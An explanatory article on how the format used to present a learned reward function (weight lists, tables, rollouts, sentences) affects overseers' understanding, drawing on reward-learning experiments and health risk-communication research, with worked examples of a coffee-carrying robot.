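# How Presentation Format Affects People's Understanding of What an AI System Has Learned to Value

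## What a learned objective is and how understanding of it is measured

A learned objective is what an AI system has come to optimize or prefer through training. Programmers can write an objective by hand, but for many tasks people find it easier to demonstrate good behavior, or say which of two results they prefer, and let a learning algorithm infer the objective. The result is usually a mathematical object, which people may want to inspect before they rely on the system. A designer can present the same information in different formats, such as a table of numbers, a chart, a recording of the system at work, an English sentence or a rule in formal logic. The format affects what readers believe about the objective and which mistakes they make.

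Two kinds of evidence are relevant to that choice. Direct evidence comes from experiments that showed people a reward function, a preference or a specification and tested their understanding of it. Transferred evidence comes from research on how people read charts and health risks, and it provides only predictions about displays of learned objectives.

### Reward functions, policies and trajectories

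Researchers usually represent an objective as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state, action or outcome. The agent tries to make the total as large as it can. A common form is linear:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here s is a state of the world, φ(s) is a list of features (measured properties of that state), and w is a list of weights, one number per feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results.

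A household robot that carries coffee from the kitchen to a desk might have a reward function with three features. "Step" equals 1 at every step of the trip, "rug" equals 1 while the robot is on the rug, and "laptop" equals 1 while the cup is close enough to a laptop to spill on it. Their weights are −1, −2 and −6. One step on the rug, away from the laptop, gives a reward of (−1 × 1) + (−2 × 1) + (−6 × 0) = −3.

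One recorded sequence of states and actions, in this case one trip to the desk, is a trajectory. Its total reward is the sum over its steps. Suppose the flat allows only three routes:

| Route | Steps | Steps on the rug | Steps near the laptop | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the laptop | 4 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| Across the rug | 6 | 3 | 0 | −12 |
| Around by the hallway | 16 | 0 | 0 | −16 |

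The robot goes past the laptop because the laptop's penalty, though by far the heaviest, applies for only one step, and both detours would lose more reward than they save. The robot's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and a trajectory that someone produces by running the robot is a rollout. The three weights don't specify a route. People can work out the route only by combining the weights with the layout of the flat, and much of their trouble with reward functions comes from having to do this.

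### How systems learn objectives, and why someone has to check

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes the problem as using a log of an expert's decisions to recover the reward the expert was optimizing. Economists face the same problem when they infer a worker's preferences from the jobs the worker takes. A common assumption is that people choose a trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(β w · φ(τ)), where φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the trajectory and β measures how reliably people pursue the reward. The algorithm looks for the weights w that make the observed demonstrations most likely. With the coffee robot's weights and β = 1, a person would walk past the laptop on about 88% of trips.

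For language models, developers more often learn from comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, a separate neural network that gives a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. Training fits the scores to the formula

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), reward models remain attractive for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify a response; elsewhere the reward may come from such a program, or from a language model that grades against a rubric.

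Neither procedure identifies a single objective. For demonstrations, this point dates back at least to work by Ng and Russell in 2000, according to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026). Suppose the coffee robot's owner demonstrates ten trips, all past the laptop. The same route is still best if the weights are reversed to −6 per step, −2 for the rug, and −1 for the laptop. Under the formula above, a person with these weights would take that route on practically every trip, so the reversed weights fit the ten demonstrations better than the true ones do. A learner could reasonably conclude that the laptop hardly matters. A reward of zero everywhere also fits in a weak sense. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) notes that it is consistent with any policy, and that an agent optimizing it could do anything.

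Further demonstrations in the same flat would not help the learner much, and moving the laptop would teach it more than another ten trips. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) found in simulations that the layouts of the environments, rather than the amount of feedback, determined how far the candidate rewards could be narrowed down.

Demonstrators' attention and beliefs also affect what a robot learns. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a fuller version of the coffee task, in which a robot arm should keep a mug upright, stay low over the table, and keep its distance from a laptop and from people. A demonstrator who concentrates on the mug may pass the laptop at varying distances, and the learner then cannot tell whether the person was indifferent to the laptop or just wasn't attending to it. *Empirical Evidence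 and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports that standard methods can also mistake a person's misconception about how the world works for a preference. If an owner avoids the rug because they wrongly believe it jams the wheels, the robot will learn to treat rugs as something to avoid.

Reward models trained on the same preference data can also differ. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten with the same settings on the same data and got widely different scores for one correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be harmless, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, and so doesn't change the predicted choices. Adding a constant can't explain differences in ranking, however. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases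 from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the reward model that started from Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one that started from Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom", so someone who had read only the preference data could not have known which of the two models they were getting.

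### Three jobs for an overseer

An overseer is a person who must judge whether a learned objective is acceptable, or correct it. This work involves three jobs that require different knowledge.

Feature understanding, or being able to name what is valued, means knowing which features the objective rewards or penalizes and how much each one matters. For the coffee robot, the overseer should be able to say that the objective penalizes time, the rug and, most heavily, the laptop.

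Policy understanding is the ability to predict which behavior the objective would produce or prefer, for example that a robot in a particular flat will carry the cup past the laptop.

To approve or correct the objective, the overseer must also compare it with what they want. *Value Alignment Verification* defines this comparison exactly for an agent that optimizes perfectly. The robot's reward R′ is aligned with the human's reward R in a given environment if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. An owner who never wants coffee near the laptop should therefore reject the robot's weights, at least for this flat, even though those weights put the laptop at the top of the list. Approving them would be a false acceptance, which means approving an objective that is wrong. In practice, people seldom have R written down, which is why Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues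 (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, treat how to know whether a reward function is correct as a research problem of its own.

### How researchers test understanding

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, noted that the field had no standard way to assess whether a person understands a reward function, and proposed four tests. Two cover features. In free response, people describe in their own words how the robot decides, and researchers code the answers. In feature sub-selection, people pick the relevant features from a list that includes irrelevant ones, and assign weights to those they pick. The other two tests cover behavior. In one, people choose the best of several trajectories, and in the other, they give a demonstration they believe is optimal.

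Later work uses a simpler feature test as well, called feature ranking. Participants put the features in order of importance, and the experimenter breaks the order down into pairwise comparisons such as "laptop matters more than rug". With W_H for the participant's set of comparisons and W_GT for the true set, the score is

FR = |W_H ∩ W_GT| / |W_H ∪ W_GT|

the number of comparisons the two sets share, divided by the number of distinct comparisons in both together. The measure is stricter than it looks. Someone who puts the laptop first but swaps the rug and the steps gets two of three comparisons right and scores 2/4, because the wrong comparison and the right one that it displaced both count in the denominator. It has a blind spot too. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*,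 define the true comparisons by the magnitudes of the weights, so a participant who believed that the robot was drawn to laptops could still earn full marks.

For policy understanding the same study uses best demonstration. The participant draws the best trajectory they can, and the score is

BD = 1 − [R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)] / [R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻)]

where ξ* is the optimal trajectory, ξ_H the participant's and ξ⁻ the worst possible one, all valued by the true reward. A perfect answer scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The 2021 proposal divided by R(ξ*) alone, which goes wrong when rewards are negative: for the coffee robot, the hallway route would have scored 1.6, better than the correct answer. Other researchers have people predict instead of demonstrate. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants learned the policy of, for example, a taxi robot that gains reward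 at recharge stations and loses it in mud, and then had to predict its actions in environments they had not seen.

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, examined whether these tests all measure the same thing. They tested people on four metrics, including feature ranking and best demonstration, and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that infers a smaller number of underlying components from which scores rise and fall together. The analysis found two components, which suggests that understanding a reward function is not a single ability. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, describes them as feature alignment (how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's) and policy alignment (how similar the resulting policies are).

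Four metrics are few for a factor analysis, and other tests might have revealed further components. But the division matches one that Sanneman and Shah proposed in 2021, before they had the data. It also counts against their suggestion in the same proposal to add the feature and policy scores into one total, because a reader who understood the weights perfectly and the behavior not at all could get a middling score.

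The coffee robot shows how that happens. Suppose a reader has the three weights and a map of the flat. She correctly ranks the features as laptop, rug, steps, so her feature-ranking score is 1. When asked for the best trip, she reasons that a robot with such a strong penalty for laptops will take the long way round, and she draws the hallway route. That route is the worst of the three, so her best-demonstration score is 0. Sanneman and Shah had warned that people may understand every feature and weight and still be unable to turn them into a plan.

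A second reader sees only rollouts, not the weights. He watches the robot pass the laptop every morning and concludes that it cares most about speed, a little about the rug and least about the laptop. His best demonstration is perfect, which scores 1, but his ranking is exactly backwards, which scores 0. He will have no reason to doubt the ranking until someone moves the laptop so that the short route passes it for two steps instead of one. The total for that route then drops to −16, and the robot surprises him by switching to the rug.

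Real participants show a milder version of the split. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah used simplified maps of varying accuracy to explain rewards to 51 people in a grid-navigation task and 47 in a task about collecting colored samples. In the grid task, participants scored lower on both tests when the maps were less accurate. In the color task, only the feature scores tracked map accuracy, so feature ranking alone would not have revealed the difference between the tasks. The researchers suggest that the color task's more complicated visuals were to blame.

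Many studies also ask people how well they think they have understood. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), participants taught a robot where objects belong around a plate, and after each of their turns they rated how much the robot had learned about each object's location. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) had people rate how well they understood the purpose of a robot's questions. Such ratings are easy to collect and are relevant to whether people will tolerate a display. But they are weak measures of understanding, since both readers above would probably have rated themselves highly.

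Researchers measure workload, the mental effort a reader reports, separately from understanding. The standard instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire people fill in after a task. Its six items are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Workload matters because a fuller explanation can improve understanding but also tire the reader, as experiments comparing types of explanation have repeatedly found. An overseer with other things to do may take in only part of a complete display.

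None of these instruments measures how well people approve or correct an objective. When researchers use feature ranking and best demonstration to test an explanation, they treat the displayed reward as the right answer, so a reader who perfectly understands a bad objective gets a perfect score. To measure false acceptance, an experimenter has to show people some wrong objectives and count how many they approve. To measure correction, the experimenter can let people repair the objective and see whether it improves. Merker and colleagues measured correction with 12 people and a real robot arm. Before asking for new demonstrations, the robot gave no guidance, performed a rollout of what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was unsure about in a sentence. Each person went through all three conditions and filled in the NASA-TLX after each. The sentence led to demonstrations that improved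 the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a normalized scale, helped by an algorithm that gave the named feature extra weight. After a rollout, the learned reward got slightly worse, by 0.016, which was statistically indistinguishable from the loss of 0.018 with no guidance.

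## What research on communicating health risks shows about format

Few experiments have tested people on displays of a learned objective, and most of those were small. There is far more evidence from medicine, where researchers have spent decades comparing ways to show numbers such as "3 in 100 people get a headache" to patients choosing a treatment. The formats they have compared include percentages, tables, bar charts and rows of colored figures. This evidence is indirect, because none of those studies showed people a reward function.

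### The Making Numbers Meaningful review

Much of this research is gathered in Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review. Its team searched seven databases for experiments that gave patients or other laypeople the same health numbers in two or more formats and measured the effect. They found 316 articles on probabilities and published the results as a series of papers in 2025. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) write in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* that researchers had previously struggled to identify best practice because studies varied so much in the formats they compared and the outcomes they measured.

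The team therefore broke each study into separate findings and indexed each finding by the reader's task, the formats compared and the outcome. Suppose researchers show readers the risks of several treatments as percentages, bar charts and icon arrays, which are grids of symbols with some colored in to represent the people affected. They then test whether readers remember the numbers and can identify the treatment most likely to help, and record which treatment readers choose. Comparing three pairs of formats on three outcomes yields nine findings.

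The index has four main tasks. In a point task, the reader looks for a single probability, such as the chance of a side effect. In a difference task, the reader looks for the gap between two probabilities, such as how much a drug lowers the chance of a relapse. In a synthesis task, the reader combines several probabilities into one judgment, as when weighing all the risks and benefits of a drug. In a time-trend task, the reader follows a probability over time.

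The studies measure comprehension by asking people to find or recall a number, pick the largest or smallest of a set (which the team calls contrast), place a number in a category such as "above average", or compute something from it. They also measure how large a risk or an effect seems, what people intend to do, whether they trust the information, and which format they like.

Pairs of experts scored each finding's credibility from 1 to 10, based on factors such as the sample size, the statistics and whether the comparison was fair. They set aside findings that scored 4 or lower. Evidence for a conclusion counts as strong if at least two findings agree and at least one is highly credible. It counts as moderate if the findings are less credible or some show no effect. A single experiment, even an excellent one, counts as weak evidence at most, and contradictory findings count as insufficient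 evidence.

The grades reflect how well findings agree, so a strong grade doesn't mean a large effect. The scores are holistic judgments by a small group, some of whom ran the experiments under review, although a colleague took the reviewer's place where there was a conflict of interest.

Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker's main conclusion is that no format is best for every task and outcome. For example, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found strong evidence that people compute differences more easily from rates such as "25 in 1,000" than from percentages. But for answering questions about a difference, percentages worked better in the one highly credible experiment. For computations from single probabilities, 11 findings on number formats conflicted, and the reviewers drew no conclusion.

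A format can also change how large an effect looks without improving readers' accuracy. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence that a treatment seems more effective when readers see a relative difference ("halves the risk") instead of absolute figures. It also finds that people prefer bar charts to icon arrays for showing differences, but there is no comparable evidence of a preference when showing single probabilities. The four findings on trust were too few or too inconsistent to support any conclusion.

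### What holds for single probabilities

Point tasks are the closest match to reading a single feature weight. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, cover the comprehension outcomes for these tasks, with 218 findings from 99 articles. Their tables grade some 60 comparisons. About 40 of them come out as insufficient, and only seven reach moderate or strong:

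| What the reader had to do | Result | Grade | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number | Icon arrays of human figures worked better than arrays of blocks | Strong | 2 |
| Answer questions about a personal risk | Adding the population average made no difference | Moderate | 2 |
| Pick the group with the best survival | Curves of survival worked better than curves of deaths | Strong | 2 |
| Pick the largest or smallest probability | Icon arrays worked better with the colored icons grouped than scattered | Moderate | 4 |
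| Choose between a sure outcome and a gamble | People gambled more when the wording stressed losses | Moderate | 4 |
| Compute with several rates | Rates with the same denominator worked better than rates with different ones | Strong | 4 |
| Compute with probabilities | Numbers plus a graphic worked better than either alone | Moderate | 8 |

In their summary, Ancker and colleagues describe the last row as a finding that people compute more accurately from a bar chart with data labels than from the numbers or the chart alone. But four of the five findings in favor of the combination came from experiments that added icon arrays to numbers. Only one involved a bar chart, and two further experiments in the same article found no benefit from adding one. A designer who puts numbers on a bar chart of feature weights is therefore relying mostly on research about icon arrays. Adding the numbers is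 still sensible, since they are easy to add and people tend to prefer labeled graphics.

Many basic questions remain open. Eleven findings compared numbers with graphics for finding or remembering a probability, with conflicting results. In two similar studies by one team, icon arrays worked better than a table in the first and worse in the second. The reviewers also could not say whether bar charts, icon arrays or pie charts are best for recall in general.

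Ancker and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to the word "comprehension", which researchers have used to mean finding a number on the page, remembering it weeks later, or calculating with it. Studies of reward functions have the same problem when they combine feature and policy scores into one total.

Weaker evidence suggests that people remember "10%" more easily than "9.966%", which is a reason not to print a learned weight to six decimal places. It also suggests that labels such as "normal" and "abnormal" help people put a number in the right category. Ancker, Benda and colleagues report in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that the evidence on shifting how people perceive a probability is far stronger than the evidence on changing their health behavior or intentions, so this research gives designers little help in changing what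 people do.

### The fact-box trial

One of the largest single experiments, *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020), compared fact boxes with plain text. A fact box is a short table showing how many people out of 100 or 1,000 experience each benefit and harm with and without a treatment. The 2,305 participants, UK residents recruited to match the national census, each received information on either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccination for older adults. Half saw a fact box, and half read the same content in sentences. All of them answered 12 questions with the information still in view, such as how many of 100 children on antibiotics had a ruptured eardrum.

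Readers of the fact box got 79.6% of the questions right, while readers of the text got 69.7% right, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Brick and colleagues had deliberately made the text clear and brief, so the gap might be wider for the prose people usually read.

About six weeks later, 1,666 participants took the test again, first from memory. Scores fell to 29.8% for the fact box and 27.7% for the text, a difference too small to matter much in practice. When participants could see the information again, scores were once more higher for the fact box, at 77.5% against 65.4%. The table evidently helped people find and use numbers in front of them much more than it helped them remember those numbers. A table should therefore help an overseer who can keep the display open while making a judgment.

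The better scores had no detectable effect on the other measures that mattered to the decision. About 63% of fact-box readers and 61% of text readers would have recommended the treatment to a relative, and the two groups trusted the information equally. They felt almost equally well informed, at 5.51 and 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although one group had made about 50% more errors than the other. An overseer's sense of having understood a display is probably an equally poor guide to which format works better.

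Some participants took "out of 100" to mean that only 100 people took part in the research, a mistake the questions had not been designed to catch. Of the 1,519 people who left comments, about 8% wrote about sample size, and many of them had misread the phrase this way. It was meant to make the numbers easy to compare, but it made the evidence look weak to these readers.

Despite the trial's size, *Making Numbers Meaningful* rates its comprehension results as only moderately credible on some outcomes. For instance, only 5 of the 12 questions asked readers to pick out a larger or smaller number, so the total score is a poor measure of that skill. The review finds weak evidence that tables help people find numbers, based on the trial and two earlier experiments, one of which found no difference.

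### Numeracy

Numeracy is the ability to understand and apply mathematical concepts. Brick and colleagues measured it with the Berlin Numeracy Test, a short set of probability problems. People with higher numeracy understood both formats better. This may be partly because people who put effort into one set of questions probably put effort into the other too. The fact box seemed to help at every level of numeracy, perhaps most at the lowest, though the researchers had not designed the trial to test this. Tasks with numbers also upset some people. Of those who commented, 15% wrote about their performance on the questions, often in apparent distress or to justify a low score.

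Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, advised designers to choose a format that fits the reader's task and to consider the reader's numeracy and graph literacy, the ability to read charts. The 2025 review doesn't establish which formats suit which readers, because studies reported their participants' characteristics too inconsistently for the team to analyze them, as Schapira (2025) explains in *Reflecting on the Universal Meaning of Numbers in Health and Risk Communication*. Giving charts to less numerate overseers and raw weights to engineers is plausible, but the review doesn't test whether it helps.

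### Animated and interactive graphics

Displays of learned objectives are often interactive, and a rollout is usually a moving picture, so research on interactive and animated health graphics is relevant here. In *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024) report that only 24 of 181 studies testing graphics of health probabilities included animation or interaction. They found no strong evidence that either works better than a still picture, and described the overall impression as one of failure.

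The studies fall into four groups, based on the purpose of the movement. Some animations let people experience a probability, for example through a slide show of patients in which one in ten had the condition. Others scattered or shuffled the icons in an array to show that chance decides who falls ill. A third group revealed information piece by piece to direct attention, and a fourth had people work with the number, for example by drawing a bar chart of it. Several experiments that seemed to favor animation had compared it with numbers alone, so the benefit may have come from having any picture. In one study, people who drew their own graph became worse at choosing the best treatment.

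Ancker and colleagues leave open whether better animations would help, and they suggest that movement may distract people from judging the size of a number. The slide shows are the closest parallel to watching rollouts, because both require the viewer to infer a general fact from a series of examples. Their poor results are a reason to doubt that people can work out feature weights from a few recordings. We can learn much less from them about policy understanding, because a recording of a robot shows the behavior the viewer is trying to predict, and a slide show of patients shows nothing equivalent.

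### From health risks to reward functions

To predict how people will read a reward display, a designer can start by asking what the overseer has to do with it and then look for the matching task in research on health risks. That research suggests a likely error. The final step is to look for direct evidence on the same judgment. For the coffee robot, the tasks match up roughly as follows:

| Overseer's question | Closest task in risk communication |
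|---|---|
| How heavy is the penalty for the rug? | Point task: find a number |
| Which feature has the heaviest penalty? | Point task: pick the largest |
| How much reward separates two routes? | Difference task: compute |
| Which route will the robot take? | Synthesis task |
| How does the penalty build up during the trip? | Time-trend task |

Feature understanding therefore depends largely on point tasks, for which the review has several usable results, while policy understanding depends on synthesis, usually of a harder kind than patients face. The calculations in the health studies ranged from subtracting percentages to working out a relative increase. A reader predicting the coffee robot's route has to work out a weighted total for every possible route. Ancker and colleagues note that good practice in health communication is to do the calculations for readers.

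*Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, lists denominator neglect as a common obstacle to understanding. People who make this error attend to the number affected and ignore the total it is out of. People can make a similar mistake with a feature weight, because a heavy penalty is more noticeable than the number of steps it applies to. On the route question, someone who makes this mistake will wrongly expect the coffee robot to go around by the hallway.

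If the analogy holds, people should predict routes better when the display gives each feature's total for a whole trip, because the penalties then have a common basis, like rates with the same denominator. This prediction has not been tested. A direct test would give one group the weights and another group the weights plus trip totals for a few example flats, then ask both to draw the best route through a flat they had not seen.

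When a direct test contradicts a prediction from health research, the direct test deserves more weight because it measured the judgment in question. But sample size also matters. Merker and colleagues tested robot feedback on only 12 people, while the fact-box trial had more than 2,000. A small study can miss a real difference between two formats, so if it finds none, the prediction from health research may still be correct.

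### Why the findings may not carry over

Some effects of format also appear outside health. *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* reports that graphics improved decisions about gambles. Health risks are known to look larger when written as "1 in X", and Pighin (2023) tested this effect in four online studies with 1,039 people and real money at stake. People avoided a lottery more often when its risk of loss was written this way. The effect disappeared when the options differed enough in value, so format may matter most when a choice is close.

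Explanations of learned objectives may have different readers from health information, which could matter more than the change of subject. Making Numbers Meaningful excluded studies of professional audiences, whereas someone overseeing an AI system may be an engineer who works with reward functions every day. Experts can misread numbers too, and *Beyond Fracture Probability* describes physicians who often went wrong with conditional probabilities but did far better when they saw the same information as counts of patients. Still, the best format for experts may differ from the best format for lay readers. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomized trial in medical education, found that counts did not help everyone, and that odds worked better when a patient had several tests in a row. In the two trials of *Framing the numerical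 findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, changing the presentation of the numbers made no difference to understanding for either biomedical students or consumers.

A reward also has no natural unit. A probability lies between 0 and 1, and 6% means 6 people in 100, but readers can interpret the coffee robot's −6 only by comparing it with the other weights. Multiplying all three weights by ten would leave the best route unchanged, though a penalty of −60 may look far more serious. This rules out some of the best-supported formats. An icon array, for example, shows a part of a whole, such as 6 colored figures among 100, and −6 is not part of any whole. Reward models for language models are a partial exception, because differences between their scores convert into probabilities. Findings about single probabilities apply more directly to these probabilities than to the raw scores.

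Finally, people can check a probability against events. If a leaflet gives a 10% chance of a side effect, researchers can follow 1,000 patients and count how many get it. But people can't check the coffee robot's weights by watching it take its usual route, since very different weights can produce the same route.

Brick and colleagues also used a different standard of success. They took the figures in their fact boxes from systematic reviews, tested whether people understood them, and treated neither accepting nor refusing the treatment as correct. Because neither decision counted as wrong, the trial can't show which format would lead overseers to make fewer false acceptances.

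## Feature weights and how they are misread

The most direct way to show a linear reward function is to print its weights. The list is exact, and anyone who also has the features can use it to compute the reward of any trajectory. Readers still misread the weights, because each one gives the reward per unit of its feature, which is easy to mistake for how much the feature matters overall.

### Units and ranges

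Suppose a café's delivery robot loses 50 points per liter of coffee it spills and 2 points per minute it is late. The cup holds only 0.1 liters, so the robot loses at most 50 × 0.1 = 5 points for a spill, but 2 × 20 = 40 points for arriving 20 minutes late. It will therefore spill the whole cup to save three minutes, although someone who compares only the weights, 50 and 2, will expect it to be careful with the coffee.

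Changing the units can reverse the apparent ranking. If the designer measures spills in milliliters and lateness in hours, the weights become 0.05 and 120. Spilling used to look 25 times as important as lateness, and now lateness looks 2,400 times as important as spilling, even though the robot behaves exactly as before.

The coffee robot from the earlier sections has a milder form of the problem. All three of its features are counts of steps, so the units match, but some of the counts vary much more than others across the three routes:

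| Feature | Weight | Lowest and highest count per trip | Size of weight × range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | −1 | 4 to 16 | 12 |
| Rug | −2 | 0 to 3 | 6 |
| Laptop | −6 | 0 to 1 | 6 |

The feature with the smallest weight can change the total the most. A reader who had seen the last column would have been less likely to expect the robot to take the hallway.

### Experiments on weights and ranges

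Decision analysts help people choose between options such as cars or job offers. They score each option on several attributes and add up the weighted scores, as a linear reward does with features. They often rescale each attribute so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 10. Each weight then has to depend on the attribute's range across the options. Price should have a much smaller weight if the cars differ by $200 than if they differ by $8,000.

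Several experiments have tested whether people make this adjustment when they set weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust too little. The adjustment can be measured with an index that is 0 when people ignore the range and 1 when they correct for it fully. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, lists von Nitzsch and Weber's results as ranging from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

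Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking people for weights. People came closer to the right weights when the question made them compare specific changes. When they rated the importance of each attribute directly, they effectively ignored the range, and Monat gives their range sensitivity index as 0.12. The index was 0.62 for swing weights, where people compare the value of going from worst to best on one attribute with the value of doing so on another. It was 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off questions, where people say how much of one attribute they would give up for another.

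Ignoring the range can be reasonable. In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and don't want to revise their judgment because of a minor change in the options. A buyer who calls price important is probably thinking of the usual differences between cars. According to Monat's summary of work by Beattie and Baron, participants didn't adjust for range in five of six experiments. They adjusted substantially in the sixth, which used arbitrary scales they couldn't relate to anything they knew. If readers of reward functions behave similarly, printing the range next to the weight should help most with unfamiliar features, such as a "smoothness score", and less with time or money.

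Even a fairly good adjustment of the weights can leave the wrong option ranked first. In an example of Monat's, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and divides the rest equally among fuel economy, performance and style. The best of three cars costs $16,100 and the cheapest costs $15,900. After rescaling, the cheapest car gets 10 for price and the best car gets 0, so the cheapest ranks first, although it is worse in every other respect. It still ranks first, by 5.07 to 4.94, when Monat corrects the weights to an index of 0.62, the level that Fischer's participants reached with swing weights.

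This evidence is indirect, because the participants were setting weights to express their own values, whereas an overseer reads weights that a machine has learned. The experiments support the prediction that readers will treat a weight as a measure of importance and adjust too little for the feature's range, but they can't show how large that error will be.

### Features that occur together

Suppose a stack of papers always lies beside the laptop, and the coffee robot's reward function has a feature for each. Every route that passes one passes the other, so only the sum of the two weights affects the total. All of these pairs produce the same behavior:

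| Laptop weight | Papers weight | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | The robot avoids laptops and ignores papers |
| −3 | −3 | The robot avoids both, but not strongly |
| 0 | −6 | The robot ignores laptops |
| +4 | −10 | The robot is drawn to laptops |

Demonstrations in this flat can't show the learner which pair is right. A learning algorithm that favors small weights will tend to split the penalty evenly, so the laptop will look only half as serious as it did in the original list. The choice matters once someone clears the papers away. With the weights in the last row, the robot would then gain 4 − 1 = 3 points for every step beside the laptop, so it would do best to stay there.

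Features can also partly overlap. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a self-driving car with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both penalties cover damage to the car, but the first also covers injuries and the second ordinary wear. Anyone who reads only one weight will underestimate how heavily the reward penalizes damage to the car. The researchers recommend giving the shared part its own attribute, or removing it from all but one attribute, and warn that this can be difficult.

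When features always occur together, such as the laptop and the papers, a designer can add up their weights and show one number for the group. This shortens the list, and the number is accurate for every situation the robot has met so far. But the number doesn't show how the penalty is divided between the two, which an overseer needs to know before the robot moves to a flat where the laptop and papers are in different rooms.

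### Rewards for progress

Agents learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping. It can easily change what the agent ends up doing, but one form of it is safe. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the best policies stay the same under potential-based shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define as

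R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state and must be 0 at states that end the task. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards, which count in full when γ is 1.

Take a task with a start, a midpoint and a goal, where reaching the goal earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. Set γ = 1 and give the midpoint a potential of 6 and the other two states a potential of 0:

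| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to midpoint | 0 | 0 + 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Midpoint to goal | 10 | 10 + 0 − 6 = 4 |
| Midpoint back to start | 0 | 0 + 0 − 6 = −6 |

The agent still earns 10 points for completing the task, but 6 of them now come at the midpoint. If someone opened a direct path from start to goal, the agent would earn 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 points on it, the same as on the longer path, so it would have no reason to prefer either. A reader who sees "midpoint 6, goal 4" will naturally conclude that the system values the midpoint for itself, and more than the goal, and would wrongly expect the agent to go through the midpoint even with the direct path open.

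Shaping preserves the best policy because it subtracts the potential of each state when the agent leaves. Over a whole trajectory, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. A real bonus for the midpoint would not be subtracted when the agent left, so the agent could collect it repeatedly by walking back and forth. Adding up the rewards around a loop therefore distinguishes the two cases. From start to midpoint and back, the shaped reward totals 6 − 6 = 0, while a real bonus of 6 would total 6. A display that shows only the rewards along a successful trip omits the −6, so its readers can't make this check.

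In a list of feature weights, shaping may look like a strong interest in progress. Suppose the coffee robot has a fourth feature that counts +1 for every meter the robot moves closer to the desk and −1 for every meter it moves away. Every route from the kitchen to the desk gives the same total, which is the distance between the two. The designer could give this feature a weight of 100, and it would dominate the list without affecting the choice of route.

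Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, so comparing the size of weights between two systems reveals little. Scale does matter in the formula for noisy human choices, where weights a tenth as large would lower the predicted share of trips past the laptop from 88% to about 42%. A learned reward may therefore have small weights because the demonstrator was inconsistent, even if they cared a lot.

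Adding the same number to every step can change which route the robot takes, even though it looks just as harmless. If each step earned the coffee robot one extra point, the routes past the laptop and across the rug would each total −6 and the hallway would total 0, so the robot would take the hallway.

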